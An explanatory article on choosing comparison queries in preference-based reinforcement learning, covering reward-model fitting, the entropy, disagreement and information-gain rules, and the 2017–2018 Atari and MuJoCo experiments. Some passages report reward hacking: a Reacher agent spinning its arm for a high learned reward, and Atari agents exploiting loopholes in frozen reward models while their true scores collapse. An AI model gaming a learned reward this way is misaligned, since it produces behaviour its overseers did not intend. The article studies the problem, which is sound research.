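# How much uncertainty-based query selection helps deep reinforcement learning from preferences

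## How does an agent learn from comparisons, and where are queries chosen?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, which might give points for each enemy ship shot down or each metre a simulated robot runs. For some tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody has a good formula, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Reinforcement learning from preferences uses such judgements to learn the reward. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network learns to score behaviour in line with many of these choices, and the agent trains on the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens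 of moving parts.

Answering questions takes people time, so many systems try to choose their questions well. They usually ask the person to compare the pairs of clips about which the learned reward is most uncertain. The alternative, drawing pairs at random, takes less computation. Nine years of experiments have not settled whether choosing by uncertainty works better, or by how much. In July 2026, a test in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for agents that must satisfy several people with conflicting preferences, showed only a "modest gain" for uncertain pairs over random ones.

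### The training loop

A segment is a short clip of behaviour, stored as a sequence of states and actions. A query is a pair of segments, and the teacher is the person or program that says which is better. Christiano and colleagues maintain two neural networks: a policy, which picks the agent's actions, and a reward model, which gives each step of behaviour a number. Three processes run in parallel.

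1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts the recorded behaviour into segments, pairs them up and sends some of the pairs to the teacher.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

Each new reward model changes the agent's rewards and therefore its behaviour, so the teacher sees new behaviour in the next queries. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds. The teacher could choose either clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell", in which case the system dropped the query. Contractors who judged Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all queries showed clips of an untrained agent. The query rate then fell during training, reaching half its initial value after two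 million frames.

Gathering comparisons throughout training helps. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

The teacher supplies choices, and the agent needs numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that works much like Elo ratings in chess. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

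P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Equal sums give one half, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until these probabilities match the recorded answers. For each query, let y be 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, summed over all answered queries, is

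loss = −Σ [ y · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) · log P(B ≻ A) ]

and training makes it as small as it can.

Suppose the current reward model scores the three steps of segment A at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and those of segment B at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Then R(A) is 2.0, R(B) is 1.0, and P(A ≻ B) is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If the teacher picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the sums a little. If the teacher picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training lowers A's scores and raises B's. The size of the gradient on the gap is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual answer, so it is nearly three times as large when the teacher picks B (0.73 against 0.27).

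In this example, the teacher doesn't say which of A's three steps was the good one, so the loss pushes equally on the scores of all three. The answer also doesn't determine the level of the scores, because adding 10 to the score of every step in both segments leaves the probability at 0.73. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on them.

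People also sometimes pick the wrong clip, even when one is plainly better. The 2017 system therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps every prediction at 95%, which limits how much a single careless answer can change the reward model.

### Where selection enters

A simulated agent can generate experience quickly, but answering queries takes people's time. Contractors in the 2017 study averaged three to five seconds per query, and each experiment with human teachers took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. In an Atari run with 5,500 queries, the teacher saw about 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or roughly half of one per cent.

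Each answer also carries little information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, put it at one bit at most and argue that asking a person thousands of such questions often does not scale. An answer that the reward model could have predicted carries far less than a bit, which is the reason for choosing queries carefully. In statistics, this is a problem of sequential design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical perspective, describes choosing each comparison to improve the reward estimate under a limited annotation budget. Below, the feedback budget means the total number of queries allowed in a run, and a run is one complete training from a given random seed.

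How much money can be saved by asking fewer questions depends on who answers them. Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same Atari run. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would already bring diminishing returns. Their calculation applies to people without special training who judge short clips of simple games, and would be quite different for a task that only an expert can judge.

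Far more pairs of segments exist than any query budget can cover. A thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs, and 1,400 queries would cover less than 0.3% of them. Scoring every pair also takes a lot of computation, so Christiano and colleagues draw a random pool of ten times as many pairs as they need, score each one, and send the top tenth to the teacher. The selection rule acts only at this point in the loop. The baseline, uniform sampling, picks queries at random and can leave everything else unchanged. Experimenters can therefore swap one rule for another and attribute any difference to the choice of queries, at least when they average over enough runs. Local pools remain common practice. *UBP2* (2026) describes them as common in earlier methods, but ranks pairs across all the stored behaviour instead.

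To score a pair, an algorithm needs some measure of what the reward model has not yet learned, and a single network gives only one prediction, with no other to compare it with. The common remedy is an ensemble of reward models trained separately on the same task. Christiano and colleagues use three, fit each to its own random resample of the answers, and train the agent on their average. The models should agree where the answers so far determine the reward, but can differ elsewhere. On the pair above, for example, one might give A a 73% chance, another 55% and the third 30%. The spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of uncertainty, but only a rough one, because three networks are a tiny sample and can all make the same mistake.

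Which behaviour enters the pool depends on how the agent learns. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy only from experience the current policy has just produced. The 2017 system used on-policy algorithms because they work better when the reward keeps changing. Its queries therefore came from recent experience and showed roughly what the agent was doing at the time. But on-policy learning needs a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses an off-policy algorithm, which keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores the entire buffer after every update. It also begins by exploring without a teacher, so that the first queries are more varied. On a simulated walking robot with a budget of 1,400 queries, it then asks 140 at a time, every 20,000 steps.

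The switch also affects query selection. A replay buffer holds old behaviour alongside new, so a pair drawn from it may show two clumsy attempts of a kind the agent no longer makes. A teacher's preference between them can still improve the reward model for some behaviour, but it may do little for the agent at its present stage. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the pairs the reward model is uncertain about often lie outside what the current policy does.

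### Simulated teachers and two measures of success

Few studies can afford people for every run, so most comparisons of selection rules use a simulated teacher. This is a program that reads the task's true reward, which the agent never receives, and answers queries from it. The simplest version always prefers the segment with the larger true total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, built a more fallible one. Given a query, their program

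- discards it if neither segment reaches a minimum total,
- declares a tie if the two totals are close,
- otherwise draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry formula, with both totals multiplied by a "rationality constant" β,
- and finally flips the answer with some small probability, 10% in their error-prone teacher.

If two segments have true reward totals of 2 and 1, the teacher picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5. Another setting makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the last steps of a segment. The benchmark varies one of these flaws at a time to isolate its effect.

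Because the experimenter knows the true reward, a study can measure both the accuracy of the reward model and the agent's return. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons whose answers the model predicts correctly, and return is the total true reward the agent collects in an episode. B-Pref divides this return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents performed equally well. A selection rule affects the return only through the reward model, but accuracy and return sometimes do not rise and fall together.

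Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report the starkest cases in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks, tested the models on held-out comparisons, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

| Task | Held-back comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
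|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (bring an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring a spoon to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward scored this behaviour at 45.0, against 3.4 for an agent trained on the true reward, but the true reward scored them at −42.7 and −5.6. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked as intended. The fault lay in the reward model, which relied on features such as joint speed that happened to be correlated with good behaviour in the comparisons. The held-out comparisons could not expose this because they came from the same source as the training ones. The fault appeared when training drove the agent into behaviour that the comparisons had not covered. Tien and colleagues had collected every comparison beforehand. Continuing to collect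 comparisons during training would have given the teacher a chance to see the spinning arm.

An agent can also earn a high return with a poor reward model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the rewards in many standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant, and the agents often did as well as with the true reward, or better. On such a task, a high return is not evidence of a good reward model, and a bad selection rule can look as good as an excellent one. Even where the reward does matter, a closer match to the true reward can come with a lower return. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports one hopping-robot dataset on which the method whose learned reward correlated less with the true one produced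 the better agent.

Direct tests of how to represent uncertainty show a milder gap between predicting preferences and training good agents. Zhou and Biyik found that their method predicted preferences as well as or better than four other methods at the same number of queries, but the agents it trained were only competitive with those trained by the other methods.

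## How does an algorithm score which comparison is worth asking?

Uniform sampling needs no score because it chooses pairs without using the reward model. The other selection rules compare candidate pairs and send the most promising ones to the teacher.

Uncertainty-based rules score each pair of segments using an ensemble of M reward models. Each model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict how likely the teacher is to prefer the first segment. The predictions are p₁ to p_M, and their mean is p̄. The rules combine these predictions differently, so they can rank the same pairs in very different orders. The ranking depends largely on how a rule treats a prediction near one half, which can have two causes.

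### Missing knowledge and real near-ties

Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give the usual names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data itself and remains however much data is collected.

Both kinds of uncertainty occur with clips of behaviour. If a simulated robot has just started to hop and no earlier query showed hopping, reward models trained on the same answers may score hopping very differently, and a few new answers would resolve the disagreement. If two clips instead show the same gait at nearly the same speed, a teacher who has to choose will pick more or less at random, and more answers would only confirm that the clips are about equally good. Such a query is wasted if the reward models already score the two clips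 alike.

Comparing two nearly tied clips can still be useful if the teacher can declare a tie, because that answer shows that the clips should get the same total reward, which the reward model may not have predicted. Christiano and colleagues saw many ties in Atari games, where two short clips often both score no points, and they judged ties informative as long as they were not too common.

### The formulas

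Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, in bits,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy sampling picks the pairs with the highest H(p̄), the entropy of the ensemble's mean predicted preference. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compute it from a single model's prediction, so their version works without an ensemble. Both versions score a pair from one probability, so they can't distinguish a near-tie from a pair the model hasn't learned to predict.

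Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain when this matters. If every answer is equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. But yes-or-no answers are noisier for some questions than for others, so the rule can keep choosing the noisiest questions, which for preferences are the near-ties.

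Disagreement sampling scores a pair by the variance of the members' predictions:

variance = (1/M) · Σ (p_m − p̄)²

A short identity shows what this leaves out:

p̄ · (1 − p̄) = variance + (1/M) · Σ p_m · (1 − p_m)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The last term is the average noise that the members predict. The variance is the rest, and it comes entirely from disagreement among the members.

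A cruder version uses hard votes. Each member votes for the segment it scores higher, and the pair's score is p(1 − p), where p is now the share of members that vote for the first segment. This is the same as rounding each member's prediction to 0 or 1 before taking the variance. Rounding removes the noise each member predicts, so a split vote counts entirely as disagreement. Shin and colleagues use hard votes, Lee and colleagues take the variance of the probabilities, and the description by Christiano and colleagues fits either version.

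Information gain measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. Computed directly, it would require refitting the model to each possible answer for each candidate pair. With 1,400 candidates and two possible answers, that means 2,800 refits before the teacher sees a single query. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using a symmetry: the information that an answer carries about the model equals the information that the model carries about the answer. The second quantity needs only the current predictions:

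information gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m)

The formula subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their mean prediction. The score is high when the mean is near one half but the individual members make confident, conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues called this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and applied it to preferences by treating each pair of items as one input to a classifier.

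### Three pairs, four scores

Suppose an ensemble of three makes the predictions below for pairs A, B and C.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Hard votes | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2/9 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.51, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2/9 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| C | 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

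Pairs A and B have the same mean, so they have the same entropy. They also get the same hard votes, because two of the three members favour the first segment in each. But the information gain for A is about 700 times the gain for B. On A, one member gives the first segment a 90% chance and another gives it 5%, so either answer strongly contradicts at least one of them. On B, all three members put that chance near 50%, so neither answer would favour one member over another by much.

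Pair C shows a different failure. All three members vote for the first segment, so the hard-vote score is zero, although one member gives the second segment a 1% chance of being preferred and another gives it 30%. Entropy sampling also ranks C below B, even though C has about 170 times B's information gain. Variance and information gain both rank the pairs in the order A, C, B.

Variance and information gain don't always rank pairs the same way. Suppose two ensemble members predict 0.90 and 0.99 for one pair, and 0.455 and 0.545 for another. The gap is 0.09 in both cases, so the variance is the same, but the information gain is 0.032 bits for the first pair and 0.006 for the second. For the first pair, the members give the less likely answer probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, so seeing that answer once is strong evidence for the first member. When the predictions are near one half, it takes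 many answers to tell the members apart.

### From scores to a batch of queries

At each feedback session, the system applies its rule to a random pool of candidate pairs, usually ten times as many as it needs, as in the 2017 system. If the pool contained only as many pairs as the session needs, every pair would go to the teacher, which is uniform sampling. A much larger pool lets the rule pick pairs with more extreme scores.

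For a session of 140 queries with 50-step segments, the pool has 1,400 pairs, so an ensemble of three must evaluate 1,400 × 2 × 50 × 3 = 420,000 steps. This is a modest amount of computation because the networks are small and a graphics processor can score many candidates in parallel. Shin and colleagues point out that the search can also stop at any time and return the best pair found so far. Once the ensemble has made its predictions, calculating information gain takes little more computation than calculating variance.

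Most of the extra computation goes into training the ensemble. Three networks need about three times as much training as one, and uniform sampling needs only one. The teacher also has to wait while the networks train. In a trial with six volunteers, Shin and colleagues couldn't update their ensemble of seven networks fast enough between questions, so they had each volunteer answer 100 random queries in advance and selected from those using their selection rules.

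### Near-duplicates within a batch

The scores above rate each pair as if it were the only query in the session. That is harmless if the system refits its models after every answer, but when it selects 140 queries at a time, the top-scoring pairs may all be versions of one question. For example, if the reward models differ in how they score hopping, almost any pair that compares a hop with a step can score high, and after the first few answers the rest add little information.

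Suppose the session includes pair A and a near-copy of it, with the same three predictions. The separate scores add up to 0.83 bits, but the two answers together provide only 0.66 bits. The first answer already shifts the odds between the members, so the copy adds only 0.24 bits. That figure assumes that the teacher's answers vary as the models predict. The simplest simulated teacher always gives the same answer to the same query, so repeating a query exactly would add nothing.

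*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) measured this problem on images of handwritten digits. When the training set contained three slightly different copies of every image and BALD chose ten images at a time, it did worse than picking images at random. Without the added copies, BALD needed 250 labelled images to reach 95% accuracy. The paper's alternative, which scores a whole batch by the information all its answers provide together, needed 200.

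Joint scoring takes much more computation. Finding the best batch would require comparing every possible batch from the pool, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one item at a time, each time adding the item that raises the joint score most. They prove that under their scoring rule this reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score. The joint score also requires a sum over every combination of answers, and 140 yes-or-no queries have 2¹⁴⁰ combinations. In their experiments, they computed the score exactly for roughly the first four items and estimated it for later items from 10,000 random samples.

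An ensemble of three also limits joint scoring, because there is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which of three equally likely models is right. A few well-chosen queries can resolve most of that uncertainty, leaving joint scoring almost no basis for ranking the remaining candidates.

Joint scoring doesn't reliably prevent repeats, either. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which the method of Kirsch and colleagues picks the same point twice, and attributes this to noise in the answers. Similarly, in the table, once A has been chosen, a second copy of A adds 0.24 bits and C adds only about 0.05, so joint scoring picks A again. Asking again is reasonable if the teacher's answers are truly random, but it wastes a query if the teacher answers consistently.

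Coverage sampling deals with repeats more directly, by choosing queries that differ from each other. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the system joins the states of a pair's two segments into one list of numbers and measures the distance between these lists. It then picks a set of pairs, called centres, so that no candidate in the pool is far from its nearest centre. This selection doesn't use the reward model, so the chosen pairs may be varied but uninformative. Hybrid sampling is meant to choose pairs that are both varied and informative. It first shortlists pairs by disagreement or entropy, then picks centres from the shortlist.

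The distance measure is rough. Swapping the two segments of a pair leaves the question unchanged but can move the pair far in this space. Lee and colleagues expected this to matter little, because a random pool rarely contains the same pair in both orders. Two clips of the same gait that start half a stride apart could also be far apart in this space, though a person would call them the same. Lee and colleagues also found that computing these distances slowed query selection.

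### How much three networks can represent

Information gain computed from an ensemble is exact only if the ensemble represents the full posterior, which is the probability of each possible reward function given the answers so far. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large neural network, so the ensemble approximates it. Christiano and colleagues called their rule, the variance across three networks, "a crude approximation".

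Some of the error comes from chance. Suppose half of the plausible reward functions favour each segment of a pair, so the pair is as contested as possible. Three models drawn at random will still all favour the same segment a quarter of the time, and hard votes then give the pair a score of zero. With seven models the chance falls to 1 in 64. Three models also allow only two hard-vote scores, 0 and 2/9, so the rule can't rank the split pairs among themselves. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs makes these errors worse, because it favours pairs on which three networks happened to disagree widely as well as pairs that are really in doubt.

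The members also aren't independent samples, because they share an architecture and learn from much the same answers. In the Reacher task, for example, three networks could all learn the same false link between joint speed and good behaviour, and would then disagree little where their predicted rewards were wrong. The 2017 system makes the members differ by resampling the answers for each one. Shin and colleagues vary only the random starting weights, and found that this produced enough variety.

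Adding members should help, but there is little direct evidence. Shin and colleagues tried ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 on a fixed dataset of a hopping robot, with three runs for each setting:

| Members | Return with disagreement sampling (hard votes) | Return with information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,025 | 1,089 |
| 7 | 1,116 | 1,092 |
| 14 | 1,100 | 1,129 |

This dataset is a poor place to test whether disagreement sampling benefits from increasing the ensemble from three to seven models. With the same learning algorithm, an agent trained on a constant reward reached 1,193 there, against 1,152 with the true reward. The larger ensemble's 90-point gain may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the reward model.

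Dropout can replace an ensemble and requires less training because it uses only one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units at each pass and treats the varying outputs as if they came from different models. Shin and colleagues used 30 passes per prediction.

### Information that changes decisions

Even a perfect posterior would leave a problem with information gain, which counts every reduction in uncertainty about the reward equally, whether or not the agent would behave differently afterwards. Value of information counts only the improvement in the agent's decisions. For a query q with answer y, and with G(π) for the return that the system currently expects from policy π,

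value of information = E_y [ max_π G(π | y) ] − max_π G(π)

The first term is the return the best policy would be expected to earn after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the return the best policy is expected to earn now.

For example, an agent can take a safe route worth 10 points or a new route equally likely to be worth 12 or 4. The new route is worth 8 on average, so the agent takes the safe one. If the teacher could reveal the new route's worth, the agent would earn 12 half the time and 10 otherwise, or 11 on average, so the answer would have a value of 1 point. If the new route were instead equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, the answer would still provide one bit of information, but its value would be zero because the agent would take the safe route either way.

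In 2017, Christiano and colleagues called value of information the ideal criterion but left it to future work. It is hard to compute because each possible answer to each candidate query defines a slightly different reward, and finding the best policy for that reward means training an agent again. Houlsby and colleagues gave a second reason to use information gain instead: the designer may not know in advance which decisions the model will be used for. In their classification experiments, information gain compared well with decision-based rules, which had access to more information and took far longer to compute. Classification is an easier setting than control, however, because a classifier's inputs don't depend on what it has learned. Shin and colleagues call their algorithm's score "value of information", but that score is either disagreement or information gain and doesn't account for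 the agent's decisions.

An algorithm can also seek information that matters for decisions without computing their value in full. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has only four moves to collect food for a person on a small grid. The robot can ask the person to rate each of the four foods, which are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Both of the routes that might be best collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so those two ratings can't affect the choice, and the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

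Lindner and colleagues' method keeps a set of candidate policies, each of which would be the best one under some plausible reward function. It builds this set by repeatedly drawing a reward function from the posterior and training a policy on it. To save computation, it updates the set only at intervals and starts training each new policy from an earlier one. The method finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, then picks the query with the highest information gain about that difference. The score is still in bits, so it is not strictly the value of information, but a query scores zero if its answer would change the estimated returns of both policies equally. In simulated driving and robot control, Lindner and colleagues report similar or better returns than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries.

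## What did the first experiments on Atari and MuJoCo find?

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on fifteen tasks with disagreement sampling, and again with random queries. They reported that disagreement sampling made the agent worse on some tasks. A follow-up study a year later, which shared three authors with the first, used only random queries.

### Fifteen tasks with hidden rewards

Eight of the tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of these, the agent moves a simulated hopper, walker, swimmer, cheetah or ant to the right. In the other three, it controls an arm (Reacher) or balances a single or double pendulum. The remaining seven tasks are the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experimenters hid each task's true reward from the agent and used that reward to measure return and to simulate an error-free teacher.

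Christiano and colleagues changed the tasks to hide the reward from the agent. In the standard robot tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls over, which already tells the agent something about the goal. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the teacher's answers. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black background so that the reward model couldn't learn to read it. They also dropped the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks, because a person watching a clip can't see torque.

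With 700 simulated answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 answers they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Answers from people typically ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, where people produced a better agent than the simulated teacher did, apparently because they had been told to prefer an upright robot.

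Atari was harder than MuJoCo. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert they eventually came close but learned more slowly, and on Breakout and Space Invaders they never reached that level. Agents struggled to learn Enduro, a driving game, from simulated answers because an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. Human teachers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true reward.

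The system as a whole worked, but all of these runs used disagreement sampling, so they can't show whether the choice of queries contributed anything.

### What each comparison isolates

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation with six variants, each of which removed or replaced something. They used a simulated teacher throughout. Each robot task had 700 answers and five runs, and each Atari game had 5,500 answers and three runs. Two of the variants draw queries at random:

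| Version | Reward models | How it picks queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | Highest variance in a pool ten times as large as needed |
| "Random queries" | 3 | At random |
| "No ensemble" | 1 | At random |

The full method and "random queries" both train three reward models and average their predictions. They differ only in how they choose the pairs to show the teacher, so comparing them isolates the effect of query selection. "Random queries" and "no ensemble" both choose pairs at random, so any difference between them comes from having three reward models instead of one. Comparing the full method with "no ensemble" mixes the two effects.

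Comparing the full method with a single model that uses random queries can hide the effects of both query selection and the ensemble. Suppose that an ensemble of three models with random queries earns a return of 1,000, while the full method and a single model with random queries each earn 900. The comparison would show no difference, even though the ensemble raised the return by 100 and selection lowered it by 100.

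An ensemble can plausibly help even without uncertainty-based query selection. In the 2017 system, each reward model sets aside about 37% of the answers to check that it isn't overfitting. If the three models set aside independent samples, about 95% of the answers are still used to train at least one model. Averaging the models' predictions also reduces errors that only one model makes.

The mixed comparison is still useful for deciding whether the ensemble and query selection together help enough to justify training three models instead of a single model with random queries. The variants didn't include entropy sampling, which needs only one model.

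### A mixed result

Christiano and colleagues plotted a learning curve for each variant on each task. They wrote of disagreement sampling that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance", but they didn't name those tasks in their discussion or give a table of final scores. Each curve comes from only three or five runs, so their overall conclusion is more reliable than the order of two close curves on a single task.

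In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Clarke (2019) wrote that disagreement sampling improved on random queries on some tasks, made no significant difference on others, and did harm on the rest. Clarke didn't name the tasks either, but tested several explanations for the pattern and concluded that the gain depends on the task and the environment.

If the ensemble's disagreement were pure noise, picking the pairs with the most disagreement would amount to picking at random. To do worse than random, the rule has to favour pairs that are less useful than average. It could do this by picking near-duplicates within a batch, or pairs that show rare behaviour the agent will never repeat. Christiano and colleagues didn't test either cause, and blamed the harm in general terms on their crude estimate of uncertainty.

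Selection also had less influence than the total number of answers suggests. Queries showing an untrained agent accounted for 175 of the 700 answers on the robot tasks and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. When the system sent the first of these queries, the reward models had not yet trained on any answers, so any disagreement came from their random starting weights. The Atari reward models also trained on only the latest 3,000 answers. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, they no longer trained on the oldest 2,500, however well the system had chosen those queries.

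Stale behaviour is a less likely culprit, because Christiano and colleagues drew their candidate pairs from the agent's latest play.

The ablation also doesn't show how many answers selection saves, which was the reason for using it. Every variant had essentially the same budget, so the curves show which variant earned more reward from the same number of answers. Measuring the saving would require training with both selected and random queries at several budgets, to find how many random queries match a smaller number of selected ones. Christiano and colleagues varied the budget only for the full method. A lower budget would also have been a more sensitive test on the robot tasks, where 700 answers already brought the full method close to training on the true reward.

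### Choices that mattered more

Gathering answers throughout training made a much clearer difference. In their discussion, Christiano and colleagues singled out the poor performance of the variant that asked for all its comparisons at the start, but didn't mention random queries. That variant's Pong agent sometimes learned only to avoid losing points, which could lead to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The variant had slightly fewer answers than the others on Atari, apparently 5,000 instead of 5,500, but such a small gap is unlikely to explain this behaviour.

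A follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), tested the same issue by freezing the reward model from the best run on each of nine games and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The agent found loopholes in the reward model, so its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. When training continues with a teacher, the teacher sees the loophole in the next clips and rates them lower.

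The timing of the queries matters because it determines which behaviour the teacher sees. Disagreement sampling only chooses among pairs of clips that the agent has already produced, so it can't select clips of a loophole that the agent hasn't found yet.

The format of the questions also mattered. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single frames instead of 1.5-second clips. Performance differed widely, and they estimated that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to achieve the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per question but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, but for longer clips their response time grew roughly in line with length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this held.

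Another variant replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated teacher gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where the experimenters reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

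### How the follow-up chose its queries

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven Atari games used in 2017. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no expert recordings, and added three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their agent first imitates an expert's recorded play and then improves on it by learning from preferences. It trains for 50 million steps, divided into 500 rounds. After each round, a teacher compares clips drawn from that round's play, and the system updates the reward model. The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons, and the others use a half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

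The system picked all these clips uniformly at random. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that ideally they would select clips by uncertainty, but that the 2017 ensemble method "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed the reward model's updates. They used a single reward model instead of an ensemble.

The slowdown comes from training three reward models instead of one. Their reward model trains on 6,250 batches of answers after each round, or about 3.1 million over a run, so three would need about 9.4 million.

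The finding that selection brought no improvement is harder to weigh, because Ibarz and colleagues gave no scores for it. They didn't say which games they tried, how many runs they made, or whether they judged by the agent's return or the reward model's accuracy. Their sentence might even describe the 2017 experiments rather than new ones. Christiano and colleagues had reported no slowdown, which suggests that the remark draws on experience of running the system. Either way, Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on both papers, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

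It would be useful to know whether they tried the rule on the games with sparse rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent scores so rarely that many random pairs end in a tie. Ibarz and colleagues noted that such games yield fewer informative answers. A rule that could avoid uninformative pairs would seem to help most there, provided the agent sometimes scores, because otherwise the ensemble can't disagree about scoring. Without demonstrations, their agent made no progress on either game.

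### How much did extra answers help?

Good selection should work like a larger budget, because the same number of answers carries more information. If a larger budget doesn't improve the agent, better-chosen queries may not either. Ibarz and colleagues list scores for the 2017 system and for their own system without demonstrations, at two budgets each:

| Game | 2017 system, 3,300 answers | 2017 system, 5,500 answers | 2018 system, 3,400 answers | 2018 system, 6,800 answers |
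|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Giving the 2017 system two-thirds more answers changed its score on only two of the six games, Q*bert and Seaquest. Its scores on BeamRider and Pong were already close to those from training on the true reward. On Enduro, the problem was exploration, which more answers about the same poor driving couldn't fix. Doubling the number of answers lowered the 2018 system's scores on BeamRider and Q*bert. Breakout scores varied greatly between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered how to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

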